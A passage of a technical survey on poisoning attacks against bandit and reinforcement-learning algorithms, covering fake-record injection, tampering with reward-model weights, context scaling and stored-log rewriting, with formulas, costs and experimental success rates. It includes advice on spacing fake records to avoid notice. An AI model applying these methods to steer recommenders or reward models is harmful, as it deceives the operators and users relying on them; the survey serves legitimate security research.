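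That seems to contradict Ma and Zhou's successful attack on Exp3, but the papers differ in what the attacker sees and how they count alterations. Ma and Zhou's attacker makes the rivals look bad in every round by altering a loss only when the learner picks a rival. If he had to prepare the alterations without seeing the choice, he would have to alter every round. An attacker who alters only $C$ rounds can change any arm's total reward, and the learner's own total, by at most $C$ each, so Exp3's true regret can exceed its usual bound by at most $2C$.

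### Adding records instead of changing them

In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng and colleagues assume that the attacker can add fake feedback records, as someone with false accounts on a restaurant app might, but cannot alter genuine ones. Each fake record names an arm and gives a reward within the valid range, and the learner treats it like any other record.

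This attacker can add a fake record for any arm at any time, whereas the 2018 attacker could alter only the reward of the arm the learner had just chosen. For the attack to succeed, the number of fake records and the total distance between the fake rewards and their arms' true averages must both be a vanishing share of the number of rounds.

Against UCB, he relies on the smaller gap that keeps the learner away from a rival it has already played often. He waits until it has played the rival $\ln T/d^2$ times, where $d$ is a number he chooses, and then adds records with the lowest valid reward until the rival trails by the gap given earlier, $3\sigma d$ plus an allowance for chance. If the rival has an average of $\hat\mu_i$ after $N_i$ plays, and $c$ is the level he wants to push it down to, he needs about

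$$\frac{\hat\mu_i-c}{c-r_{\min}}\,N_i$$

fake records, where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest valid reward.

In the earlier example, with 14 plays and a gap of 0.3, assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and leave aside the allowance for chance. If the target averages 0.5 and the rival 0.6, the attacker has to bring the rival down to 0.2, which takes 28 zeros. If the target averages 0.35 instead, he has to bring the rival down to 0.05, which takes 154. If the target averages less than 0.3, no number of zeros is enough. He would then have to choose a smaller $d$ and let the learner play the rival more often before he acts. The proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that the target's true average is well above the lowest valid reward.

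A burst of identical records might also attract attention. Zeng and colleagues therefore designed a second attack, which adds records in limited batches at intervals to maintain the gap, and proved that it also succeeds. They extended the method to Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and other learners that return only a limited number of times to an arm whose average stays lower.

### Fake records in the starting data

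Many systems give a new learner a log of earlier feedback so that it doesn't start from nothing. In *Beyond Reward Suppression* (October 2026), Zeng and colleagues assume that the attacker can add fake records only to this log. The attacker knows the learner's rule, the horizon and the genuine records already in the log. Zeng and colleagues measure the attack by the number of fake records. In their main result, the attacker wants UCB to pick the target in every round after the start.

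As in the 2018 attacks, fake positive feedback for the target loses its effect as genuine showings accumulate, while a rival's false average lasts. Suppose the target has a true click rate of 0.01 and the attacker plants 100 fake clicks for it. After 1,000 genuine showings its average is 0.10, and after 100,000 it is 0.011. If a rival has 3 clicks in 5 genuine showings and the attacker plants 100 fake non-clicks, the rival's average falls to 0.03 and stays there until the learner shows the rival again.

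Jun and colleagues left the target alone for this reason, but their attacker could lower a rival's average without limit. Here the attacker cannot push that average below the lowest valid reward, and UCB still adds a bonus to it. If the target's true average is also near the bottom of the range, the attacker has no room to push the rivals below it and has to raise the target's average.

Take rewards between 0 and 1 and a target whose true average is close to 0. Let $\rho$ be the height at which the attacker wants to hold the target's average until the end of the run. By then the learner will have collected about $T$ genuine rewards from the target, so he needs about $\rho T$ fake rewards of 1. Shrinking each rival's bonus below $\rho$ takes another $9\sigma^2\ln T/\rho^2$ zeros per rival. The total is

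$$\rho T+\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\ln T}{\rho^2}.$$

The table shows the trade-off for ten arms, a million rounds and clicks as rewards, with $\sigma=1/2$.

| Height $\rho$ | Fake records praising the target | Fake records against the nine rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20,000 | 699,000 | 719,000 |
| 0.04 | 40,000 | 175,000 | 215,000 |
| 0.08 | 80,000 | 44,000 | 124,000 |
| 0.16 | 160,000 | 11,000 | 171,000 |

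The minimum is at

$$\rho=\left(\frac{18\sigma^2(K-1)\ln T}{T}\right)^{1/3},$$

which gives the order already quoted for UCB, $T^{2/3}(K\ln T)^{1/3}$. Raising $\rho$ by one percent adds one percent to the praise and saves about two percent of the records against the rivals. The two effects cancel when the praise is twice as large, so the attacker spends two thirds of his records on the target.

Zeng and colleagues proved that no attack on UCB can do better, apart from terms that become negligible in long runs. Their argument looks at the last round. If the learner picks the target there, every rival's average plus bonus must be no higher than the target's. Let $n_K$ be the number of fake records for the target and $M$ the number for all the rivals together. The condition then requires

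$$n_K^2\,M\ge\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\,T^2\ln T}{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})^2},$$

up to small corrections, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest valid reward. For a given product $n_K^2M$, the sum $n_K+M$ is smallest when $n_K=2M$. An attacker who refuses to praise the target at all has only the target's own small bonus to work with, and he would need a number of records proportional to $T$.

An attack on UCB that uses as few records as possible must use two thirds of them to make the target look better. If the attacker lets the learner choose the other options occasionally and uses somewhat more records, but still on the same order, a fixed share must still go to the target. This requirement is proved only for UCB. The same paper's attacks on Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy use two thirds and one half of their records on the target, respectively, but other attacks on those learners might divide the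 records differently.

The old advice holds when the target is well above the lowest reward. If it is $\Delta$ above, the attacker needs only on the order of $K\ln T/\Delta^2$ fake records, or $K\ln T$ if $\Delta$ is fixed. With clicks as rewards, a million rounds and a target known to have a click rate of at least 0.4, about 190 fake zeros per rival and one fake click for the target are enough. The advice applies when $\Delta$ is above about $(K\ln T/T)^{1/3}$. For ten articles and a million visitors that threshold is 0.05, so an article with a click rate of one or two percent falls below it.

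The attacker must also be able to tell from the genuine records that the target lies above the line. With five genuine clicks or non-clicks per article, his allowance for chance is wider than the range from 0 to 1. He therefore has to plan as if the target's average were 0 and alter more feedback, even if visitors like the article.

The same trade-off applies to the case Liu and Lai left open, in which the attacker swaps actions and the target is the worst arm. The attacker could carry out the target whenever the learner picks another arm, and carry out a better arm in a small share of the rounds when the learner picks the target, to raise the target's average by $\rho$. By a rough calculation, the number of swaps of the first kind is proportional to $K\ln T/\rho^2$ and the number of the second kind to $\rho T$. Balancing the two suggests that about $T^{2/3}(K\ln T)^{1/3}$ swaps should be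 enough, as long as some arm is better than the target.

### The test on film ratings

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on UCB with ratings from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They counted four stars or more as a reward of 1 and anything less as 0. The target was *Glitter*, which had 11 favourable ratings out of 669, the smallest share above zero in the collection. The other options were the films with the most ratings, and the learner started with five genuine ratings for each film. Under attack, UCB picked *Glitter* in every round after those initial ratings, in every repetition.

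They compared this with Rangi and colleagues' simple method, in which an attacker watches the learner throughout and sets every rival's reward to 0. Under that attack, with ten films and a million rounds, the learner still picked other films in nearly half of the rounds. The target, *Glitter*, has an average reward of only 0.016, and a rival with an average of 0 keeps a bonus larger than that until the learner has played it about 115,000 times. The attacker with far less access did better because he could report high rewards for the target and add records for films the learner had not chosen.

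The attack still requires many fake records at this scale. The formula gives about 124,000 for ten arms and a million rounds, or 12 percent of the total. The share falls to 3 percent for a hundred million rounds. The analysis assumes that the genuine log is small and that the learner treats every record as genuine. A longer genuine log would make the averages harder to shift, but it would also shrink the rivals' bonuses in advance, and Zeng and colleagues leave open which effect is larger.

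### Tampering with the model that gives the rewards

Some learners get their rewards from a model instead of from people. Developers who want to find the best of several image generators can treat each generator as an arm and use a reward model, a program that scores images, to judge its output. To save effort, they may run the bandit algorithm on stored images, so that each play takes the next image from the chosen generator's file. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studied an attacker who changes the reward model's weights before the algorithm starts and does nothing while it runs. The attacker can read the stored images but cannot alter them.

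UCB makes no random choices, so he can calculate in advance what it will do. Suppose the reward of an item $X$, a list of $d$ numbers, is $w\cdot X$, where $w$ is the list of weights. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the weights. For the learner to prefer arm $i$ to arm $j$ in round $t$, he needs

$$(w+\delta)\cdot(S_i-S_j)>\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_j}}-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_i}},$$

where $S_i$ is the average of the items that the learner has taken from arm $i$ so far. He can write down such a condition for every round and let standard software find the smallest $\delta$ that meets them all. Where the goal is only to keep the learner away from the best arm, a faster method adds a condition just for those rounds in which the learner would otherwise pick it. In the experiments, the number of these conditions grew only like $\ln T$.

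These attacks get easier as $d$ grows. If the random part of an item has a spread of 1 in each of its $d$ numbers, its length is about $\sqrt d$. To raise the item's score by 1, the attacker needs to move the weights only $1/\sqrt d$ in the direction of that random part, which is 0.03 for a thousand numbers and 0.001 for a million. Such a small shift barely changes the scores of unrelated items.

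Hosseini and colleagues claim that with enough dimensions the attacker can dictate the learner's entire sequence of choices. Their proof relies on the $(T-K)(K-1)$ conditions being linearly independent. They cannot be independent when there are three or more arms and the run is long, because they all come from at most $T$ stored items. The conclusion still seems to hold, by a simpler argument. If $d$ is at least $T$ and the items are in general position, the attacker can set each running average separately and only has to give higher averages to the arms whose turn comes sooner. Their bound on the size of the change, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ up to logarithmic factors, relies on the same independence and needs a new proof.

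The experiments support the claim that small changes are enough. With a linear reward model, every attack on UCB, epsilon-greedy and a rule that explores first and then commits to one arm succeeded, while random changes to the weights had almost no effect. Hosseini and colleagues then used five image generators, each producing 100 images for each of 30 text prompts. They altered a small part of two public reward models, one that rates how well an image fits its prompt and another that rates the image's beauty. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for about 80 percent of the prompts.

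The attacker needs to know the order in which the learner will see the items. The attack succeeded much less often when the researchers shuffled the first half of the stored data after the attacker had chosen the changes.

### Fake feedback outside the laboratory

Outsiders add false praise to real websites. Zeng and colleagues cite 2022 research by Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and others, who observed Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers through private Facebook groups. The sellers refunded the purchase in exchange for a five-star review and sometimes also paid a commission.

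This shows that an attacker can buy valid records that favour a target, as the two papers on fake records assume. It is weaker evidence that sellers buy them to steer a learning algorithm, because shoppers read reviews too, and sellers would have reason to buy praise even if no algorithm used it.

None of the five papers reports an attack on a deployed bandit. Their experiments use simulated learners, and some take the rewards from real film ratings or stored images.

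## From 2018: learners that use context

The learners described so far keep one average for each article and treat all visitors alike. Many recommenders also use facts about the visitor or the article. They learn patterns across records, so a false reward can change their predictions about visitors or articles whose records the attacker never touched. Depending on the problem, this can help the attacker or prevent him from reaching his goal.

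### Rewards that depend on features

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context before it chooses. The context is a list of numbers $x_t$ that describes the visitor. The usual assumption is that the reward is a linear function of these numbers:

$$r_t=x_t\cdot\theta_a+\text{noise},$$

where $\theta_a$ is an unknown list of weights for article $a$. Suppose the first number is 1 for visitors who read sport and the second is 1 for visitors who read politics. An article with weights (0.5, 0.1) has a click rate of 0.5 among people who read only sport and 0.6 among people who read both. The learner estimates the weights from all the article's showings, so a click from a sports reader also raises its prediction for someone who reads both.

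In the related linear bandit, the features belong to the arms. Article $a$ has known features $x_a$ and expected reward $x_a\cdot\theta$, where $\theta$ is an unknown list of weights shared by all articles. A click on one article therefore changes the learner's estimates for other articles with similar features.

LinUCB, the rule that Li and colleagues tested on Yahoo's front page, extends UCB to features. In the contextual model it picks the article with the highest value of

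$$x_t\cdot\hat\theta_a+\alpha\sqrt{x_t^{\top}V_a^{-1}x_t},\qquad V_a=\lambda I+\sum_s x_s x_s^{\top}.$$

Here $\hat\theta_a$ is a least-squares estimate of the weights, the sum runs over the visitors who have seen article $a$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are settings of the algorithm. The bonus is large when the site has rarely shown the article to visitors like this one. If the context is always the single number 1, $V_a$ is the number of times the site has shown the article, plus $\lambda$, and the bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of that total, as in ordinary UCB.

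### Editing the log for one kind of visitor

In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (2018), Ma, Jun and colleagues studied a news site that updates its rule for choosing articles overnight. The attacker edits the stored rewards so that the next day the site shows a target article to one kind of visitor, $x^*$.

Like Liu and Shroff's offline attacker, he looks for the alterations with the smallest sum of squares, here those that put the target's prediction plus bonus for $x^*$ slightly above every rival's. If he adds $\Delta_s$ to the reward from visitor $x_s$, the article's prediction for $x^*$ moves by

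$$\bigl(x^{*\top}V_a^{-1}x_s\bigr)\,\Delta_s.$$

The attacker therefore makes his largest changes to the records of visitors who resemble $x^*$. Suppose the site has shown the target to 100 people who read only sport and 100 who read only politics. To raise the predicted click rate for the sport-only readers by 0.1, he turns about 10 of their non-clicks into clicks. The prediction for people who read only politics stays the same, but the prediction for people who read both also rises by 0.1.

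Ma and colleagues tested the attack on a log of 8,000 visits from Yahoo's click data, recorded one morning in May 2009. The site had 20 articles to choose from, and the attacker always targeted the one that looked worst for the chosen kind of visitor.

| Kind of visitor | Visits in the test data | Records changed | Test visits that got a different article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 5,508 | 82 | 54% |
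| In between | 106 | 9 | 7.5% |
| Rarest | 1 | 19 | 50% |

The attacker only had to change a few non-clicks on the target article to clicks. But an attack aimed at a type of visitor who appeared only once changed the article chosen for half of the 163,667 test visits, which an operator might well notice. In simulations with more features, the median share of other visitors affected fell from 44 percent to under 4 percent, so such an attack may be harder to spot on a site with detailed profiles.

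The attack can fail when data is scarce. If neither the target nor some rival has any records from visitors who share a feature with $x^*$, both predictions are 0 whatever the rewards are. The choice between them then depends only on their bonuses, which the attacker cannot change by editing rewards, so he cannot put the target ahead if the rival's bonus is larger. As the learner explores, it collects the records he needs, and with a large log he can target practically any kind of visitor.

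### Suppressing the rivals for every visitor

Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, considered an online attacker who wants the learner to choose a target article for nearly all visitors. Whenever the learner picks another article, the attacker replaces the reward with random noise that averages 0. He doesn't change the target's rewards.

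If the target's expected reward is at least $\nu$ for every visitor, a learner with regret at most $R_T$ plays the rivals at most $R_T/\nu$ times, by the same argument as for the oracle attack. For LinUCB, the paper proves a bound of order $(\ln T)^2$ on these plays, although its abstract describes the attack cost as logarithmic.

The false rewards have a fixed average, so the learner's ordinary guarantee applies to them. Garcelon and colleagues point out that the false rewards from ACE, Liu and Shroff's attack, have no fixed average because its alterations change over time. They still adapted ACE to contexts, and in eleven of twelve comparisons it made the learner pick the target more often than the attack with a proof did.

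The experiments tested four learners on simulated problems, MovieLens, and Jester, a collection of joke ratings. Each run lasted a million rounds. On MovieLens, LinUCB chose the target in 2.5 percent of rounds without an attack and in 93 percent when the attacker replaced the other options' rewards with noise. The lowest rate under attack was 78 percent, for a linear version of Thompson sampling on Jester.

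### When a linear bandit can be attacked at all

In the contextual model, each article has its own weights, so the attacker can lower the learner's predictions for one article without affecting the others. But in a linear bandit the articles share weights, so making one rival look worse can make another look better. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, proved that in some of these problems no attack on LinUCB can succeed, even though LinUCB was not designed to resist attacks.

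Their test asks whether there are false weights under which the target would be the best article. Let $\tilde x$ be the target's features and $\theta^*$ the true weights. The test looks for the false weights $\tilde\theta$ that give the largest lead $\epsilon$:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\tilde\theta,\,\epsilon}\;\epsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad&\tilde x\cdot\tilde\theta\ge x_a\cdot\tilde\theta+\epsilon\;\text{ for every rival } a,\\&\tilde x\cdot\tilde\theta=\tilde x\cdot\theta^*,\\&\lVert\tilde\theta\rVert\le1.\end{aligned}$$

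The second line keeps the target's expected reward at its true value, and the third keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the true ones. The problem is attackable exactly when the largest possible $\epsilon$ is positive.

If it is positive, the attacker reports a reward generated from $\tilde\theta$ when the learner plays a rival, and the true reward when the learner plays the target. The rewards the learner receives then all fit a single linear problem in which the target is best, so the attack succeeds against any low-regret learner, as the oracle attack does.

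The harder half of the proof shows why the attacker must leave the target's own reward nearly unchanged. Suppose the learner plays the target 990,000 times in a million rounds, and the attacker's alterations total 10,000. Even if the attacker applied all of them to the target, its average reward would move by only about 0.01. In a successful attack, the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so this shift goes to zero as the run gets longer.

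If LinUCB picks the target in a late round, the target's predicted reward plus bonus must be the highest. LinUCB has played the rivals rarely, so their bonuses are larger than the target's, and the target must therefore have the highest predicted reward too. LinUCB's estimated weights would then predict the highest reward for the target, and that prediction would be close to the target's true reward. If no weights can meet both conditions, the attack cannot succeed.

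### Two rivals on opposite sides

Suppose a site describes each article by its amount of local news and its political slant. The target has features (1, 0), and its two rivals have (2, 1) and (2, −1). Readers like local news and do not care about slant, so the true weights are (1, 0). The target's expected reward is 1 and each rival's is 2.

Since the target's reward must stay at 1, the first false weight must also stay at 1. The attacker can choose only the second one, $b$. The rivals then seem to earn

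$$2+b\qquad\text{and}\qquad2-b.$$

The attacker needs $b<-1$ to put the first rival below the target and $b>1$ to put the second below it, and no value of $b$ does both. He can persuade the learner that readers prefer one slant or the other, but either belief makes one rival look even better. The two rivals' rewards always add up to 4, so at least one looks worth 2 or more. The best lead he can give the target is therefore −1, so the attack fails.

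If the site has only the first rival, the attacker can choose $b=-2$. He takes 2 off that rival's reward whenever the learner plays it, so the rival seems to earn 0. The theorem limits the length of the weight vector to 1, and (1, −2) is longer than that, but dividing all the features and weights by ten meets the limit without changing the comparison.

With both rivals present, the attacker could still make the target look best by changing the target's own reward, but he would have to lower it. If the first weight is $c$, the target looks better than both rivals only when $c<-|b|$, so its reward has to seem negative. He would then have to subtract more than 1 from the target's reward in nearly every round.

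The attacker can succeed with the same three articles if he picks a different target. Suppose he wants the learner to choose (2, 1), whose true reward is 2. With false weights of (0.5, 1), its reward is still 2, while (1, 0) and (2, −1) seem to earn 0.5 and 0. The features can therefore prevent an attacker from promoting one article but still let him promote another.

In an ordinary bandit each arm has a separate coordinate, so the attacker can lower the rewards of rival arms independently. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary bandits are always attackable if the false weights are allowed to be large enough. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a corresponding test for learners whose actions also change their later situation.

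### Finding out whether the attack is possible

The test uses the true weights only through the target's expected reward. An attacker who knows the articles' features therefore has to learn just one number, but he needs true rewards from the target to estimate it. Wang and colleagues designed an attack in two stages:

1. For the first $T_1$ rounds, he replaces every reward with one from an invented problem in which the target is best. The learner plays the target most of the time, and he records the true rewards it would have received.
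2. He runs the test with his estimate. If an attack looks possible, he stops altering the target's rewards, apart from one large correction, and from then on alters only the rivals' rewards.

The correction cancels the false rewards that the target received in the first stage. If that stage lasted 1,000 rounds and overstated the target's reward by 0.5 in each round, the attacker has to report a reward of about −500 in a single round, which any operator who looked at the data would notice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a learner could also detect the change in rewards between the stages.

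Against LinUCB, the best length for the attack's first stage is of order $\sqrt T$, and the attack changes the feedback by a total of order $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Against Robust Phase Elimination, a linear bandit algorithm built to withstand some alteration, the total rises to order $T^{4/5}$. Over a million rounds, these totals are about 32,000 and 63,000, ignoring constants.

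The attack succeeded against both learners in simulations with 30 arms, ten features and 10,000 rounds. The researchers redrew each random problem until it passed the test, so the simulations support the claim that such problems can be attacked. They didn't include any problems that failed the test, so only the proof supports the claim that those resist attack.

### Altering what the learner sees

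All these attacks falsify the reward but leave the learner with a correct record of who visited and what it showed them. An attacker can instead leave the rewards alone and change the description of the visitor, so that the learner records a genuine reward under a false context. He has to do this before the learner chooses. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) extends a third kind of attack from ordinary bandits, in which the attacker replaces the article the learner chose with another, and the learner credits the reward to its original choice.

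Garcelon and colleagues attack LinUCB by scaling up the context. If LinUCB is about to choose a rival for visitor $x$, the attacker presents $\alpha x$ instead, where $\alpha > 1$. LinUCB's choice stays the same, because every prediction and every bonus grows by the same factor. But the reward still comes from the real visitor, so it is too small for the scaled context, and LinUCB estimates the rival's weights at $1/\alpha$ of their true values.

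Suppose a rival has a click rate of 0.8 among visitors with context (1, 0), and the target's rate is 0.2. The attacker multiplies the context by 10, so LinUCB receives (10, 0). It attributes the click rate of 0.8 to this altered context and estimates the rival's first weight at 0.08. When it next receives an unaltered (1, 0), it predicts 0.08 for the rival and 0.2 for the target. In general, the attacker multiplies by $\alpha=2/\nu$, where $\nu$ is again a lower limit on the target's expected reward, which the attacker has to know, perhaps from an earlier advertising campaign.

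Exaggerating the context also reduces exploration, which false rewards cannot do directly. The matrix $V_a$ contains the square of the context, so multiplying the context by 10 makes one showing count as 100 showings to that visitor. The rival's bonus for ordinary visitors shrinks along with its predictions, so LinUCB is less likely to try the rival again.

The proof bounds the total size of the attacker's changes to the contexts by a multiple of $(\ln T)^3$. It assumes that genuine contexts are much smaller than the largest the learner accepts. Where features are yes-or-no facts, a value of 10 would be as easy to spot as a click count of −3. The attacker must also know in advance which article the learner will pick, which in theory rules out randomised learners.

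In practice they were not always safe. The table gives the share of a million rounds in which the learner chose one of the attacker's targets, which made up 30 percent of the arms.

| Learner | Simulated problems | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, no attack | 29% | 27% | 31% |
| LinUCB, attacked | 99% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy, no attack | 26% | 26% | 32% |
| Epsilon-greedy, attacked | 90% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
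| Thompson sampling, no attack | 27% | 26% | 33% |
| Thompson sampling, attacked | 31% | 97% | 99% |

Thompson sampling resisted the attack only in the simulated problems. Garcelon and colleagues suspect that its random draws sometimes led it to pick a target while the context was exaggerated, which would make the target look worse too.

They also consider an attacker who controls a single user's device, for instance through malware, and can change that user's cookies. He looks for the smallest change to the context that makes the learner choose his target on this visit. Such a change may not exist. If the target's weights are the average of two rivals' weights, its predicted reward for any visitor is the average of theirs, so it can never exceed both. For LinUCB, the attack is possible when some plausible weights for the target lie outside the region that the rivals' plausible weights span.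 The attack succeeded between 88 and nearly 100 percent of the time, depending on the data. The total change he must make grows in proportion to the number of visits, because he has to alter the context every time.

### An attacker that learns how to alter contexts

Newer recommenders often replace the linear formula with a neural network. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, designed an attack on such learners called AdvBandit. The attacker sees the true contexts and the learner's choices, but not the rewards or the learner's network. He may change each feature by a small amount before the learner chooses, and only in a limited number of rounds. AdvBandit works as follows:

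1. It trains its own network to imitate the learner. From past choices, it infers a predicted reward and an uncertainty for each arm that would explain them. It retrains regularly on recent rounds, because the learner keeps changing.
2. It scores each new context by how likely an attack is to succeed, how much it would cost the learner, and how well it would escape notice. It attacks only if the score is high compared with earlier rounds.
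3. It chooses three weights, which set the importance of reaching the target, of keeping the altered context looking normal, and of avoiding sudden changes between rounds.
4. It uses the imitation network to compute the alteration that best meets these aims, and presents the altered context to the learner.

Choosing the weights in step 3 is itself a bandit problem, where each arm is a combination of three numbers between 0 and 1. AdvBandit solves it with a version of UCB for continuous choices, so the attacker also explores.

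Telikani and Gandomi tested it for 5,000 rounds on Yelp reviews, MovieLens and Disin (a fake-news collection), with 200 attacks in the standard setting. They compared it with the attacks by Ma and colleagues and by Garcelon and colleagues, the action-swapping attack, and two methods designed for image and graph classifiers. The table gives the success rates on Yelp. One of the learners, RobustBandit, comes from *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2021).

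| Learner | How it chooses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | Highest prediction plus bonus | 79% |
| Neural-LinUCB | Highest prediction plus bonus | 77% |
| NeuralTS | Random draws, as in Thompson sampling | 66% |
| RobustBandit | Designed to withstand attacks | 58% |
| R-NeuralUCB | Designed to withstand attacks | 53% |

AdvBandit made R-NeuralUCB pick the attacker's target 47% to 55% of the time, compared with 21% to 33% for the best alternative, the action-swapping attack. AdvBandit caused 2.8 times as much regret as the other attacks but took 3.5 times as long to run.

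These figures come from AdvBandit's designers, and the other attacks had different aims. The regret is also hard to interpret. It was 673 in the standard setting, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the paper's theory assumes, 200 attacked rounds can add at most 200 to the regret. The rest would have to come from rounds without an attack, either because earlier attacks did lasting damage or because the learner made ordinary mistakes.

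The theory is less convincing than the experiments. The guaranteed loss per attack is the true gap between the best arm and the target, minus an amount that grows with the size of the permitted alteration $\epsilon$. According to the paper, a positive value means the alteration is large enough to close the gap, but by this formula a smaller alteration makes the value larger. At $\epsilon=0$ the attacker changes nothing, yet the theorem would still imply a regret proportional to the number of attacks, minus smaller terms. If the attacker "attacked" in half of all rounds, this would contradict the paper's assumption that the learner has low regret when nobody interferes.

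## From 2020: agents whose actions change their situation

A news site's choice of article affects whether a visitor clicks, but not who visits next. In many other problems, a choice also changes what the learner faces afterwards. A robot that turns left reaches different ground from one that turns right, and a doctor's treatment changes the patient's condition at the next visit. Reinforcement learning is the study of such learners, called agents.

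Controlling an agent is harder than controlling a bandit learner because the attacker has to control what the agent does in many situations, and can alter the feedback from a situation only when the agent reaches it. From 2019, researchers worked out when such attacks can succeed, and in 2026 one group proposed a test for deciding in advance whether an attack can succeed.

### States, policies and long-run value

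At each step, the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$. The probabilities of the possible next states, called transitions, depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The return is the sum of all later rewards, where a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

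Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, use a row of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, but if it moves left from the leftmost state, it hits a wall and stays put. Each move earns $-0.1$, and reaching the goal earns 1. Suppose the last move earns 1 in total and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The best policy is always to move right, which gives the four states before the goal values of 0.458, 0.62, 0.8 and 1, from left to right. Each value is the reward for the next move plus 0.9 times the value of the next state, so the second state's value is $-0.1+0.9\times0.8=0.62$.

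Actions have values too. The value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking it once and then following the best policy:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

In the leftmost state, moving right is worth 0.458. Moving left wastes a step and is worth $-0.1+0.9\times0.458=0.312$.

Q-learning estimates these values from experience. The agent keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, and after each step it updates one entry:

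$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the new observation moves the old estimate. The agent in Zhang and colleagues' paper chooses by epsilon-greedy.

Because each estimate depends on the next state's estimates, a false reward also changes the estimates for earlier states. If an attacker changes the reward for the last move from 1 to 0.2, the value of the state before the goal falls by 0.8, and the value of the leftmost state eventually falls by $0.8\times0.9^3\approx0.58$. The attacker can therefore influence a choice by altering rewards that come later, but an alteration meant for one state can also change the agent's choices in others.

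### Rewriting a stored log

An attacker who edits a stored log does not have to wait for the agent to visit a state. Ma, Zhang, Sun and Zhu studied this attacker in 2019. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021), he can access every recorded state, action, reward and next state, and he knows the learner's algorithm. The agent estimates the rewards and transitions from the log, then computes the best policy for those estimates. The attacker changes only the rewards, and looks for the smallest change that makes his target policy $\pi^\dagger$ optimal under the agent's estimates.

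If he measures the cost by total size, his problem is

$$\min_{r}\;\sum_t|r_t-r_t^0|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ge\hat Q(s,a)+\eta\;\text{ for all } s \text{ and all } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s).$$

Here $r_t^0$ is a true reward, $r_t$ its altered version, $\eta$ a small margin, and $\hat Q(s,a)$ the estimated value of taking $a$ and then following the target policy. The attacker leaves the log's transitions unchanged, so every $\hat Q$ is a weighted sum of the rewards and the conditions are linear in the rewards.

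Suppose the log for the chain holds ten records of each move in each state, and the attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost state. He can do this by adding slightly more than 0.146 to each recorded reward for hitting the wall, or about 1.5 in total. Lowering the reward for moving right from that state instead would mean taking 1.46 off each record, or about 15 in total. Raising the reward requires a tenth as much change because an agent that stays at the wall expects to collect the false bonus at every step, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the discounted sum of those bonuses is ten times a single bonus.

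The comparison reverses for an online attacker over a long run, for the same reason as in the bandit attacks. He would have to add the bonus every time the agent hit the wall.

Ma and colleagues' tests, which Zhang (2021) includes in his thesis, *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking*, used a two-state problem, several grid worlds and a simulated vehicle. Small changes to the vehicle's reward at each step made it drive to a place the attacker had chosen. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) set up a similar problem for stored human preferences, where the attacker flips labels instead of changing rewards.

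### Changing where an action leads

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who teaches the agent a target policy by altering either the rewards or the transitions. Altering the transitions changes where the agent's actions lead but leaves the rewards genuine.

In the chain, the attacker cannot make hitting the wall the better choice just by making the agent's attempts to move right from the leftmost state fail. Even if they always failed, the two moves would be equally good, because the chain has no state worse than the leftmost one. He could instead make hitting the wall carry the agent two states to the right. If this happened in at least 48 percent of attempts, the agent would prefer hitting the wall to moving right. An attack on transitions therefore depends on which states exist, since the attacker needs a bad state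 to send the agent to after a rival action or a good state to send it to after the target action.

The attacker may not need direct access to the environment. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attack works through the behaviour of a second agent in the learner's environment.

### How large each alteration must be

Zhang and colleagues instead let the attacker alter the reward at every step for as long as he likes, but by at most $\Delta$ each time. He knows the environment and can see the agent's table of estimates. They asked how large $\Delta$ must be for him to make a Q-learning agent follow the target policy in all but a finite number of rounds.

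If the attacker can change each reward by at most $\Delta$, he can change a return by at most $\Delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Zhang and colleagues proved that the agent's estimates end up within this distance of the true values if its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The attacker can raise one action's estimate and lower another's by at most this amount each, so he cannot reverse a lead larger than $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$.

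The theorems give three thresholds. Let $g(s)$ be the amount by which the best action in state $s$ beats the best action that the attacker would accept there, and let $m$ be the smallest lead that the best action has over the runner-up in any state. Then

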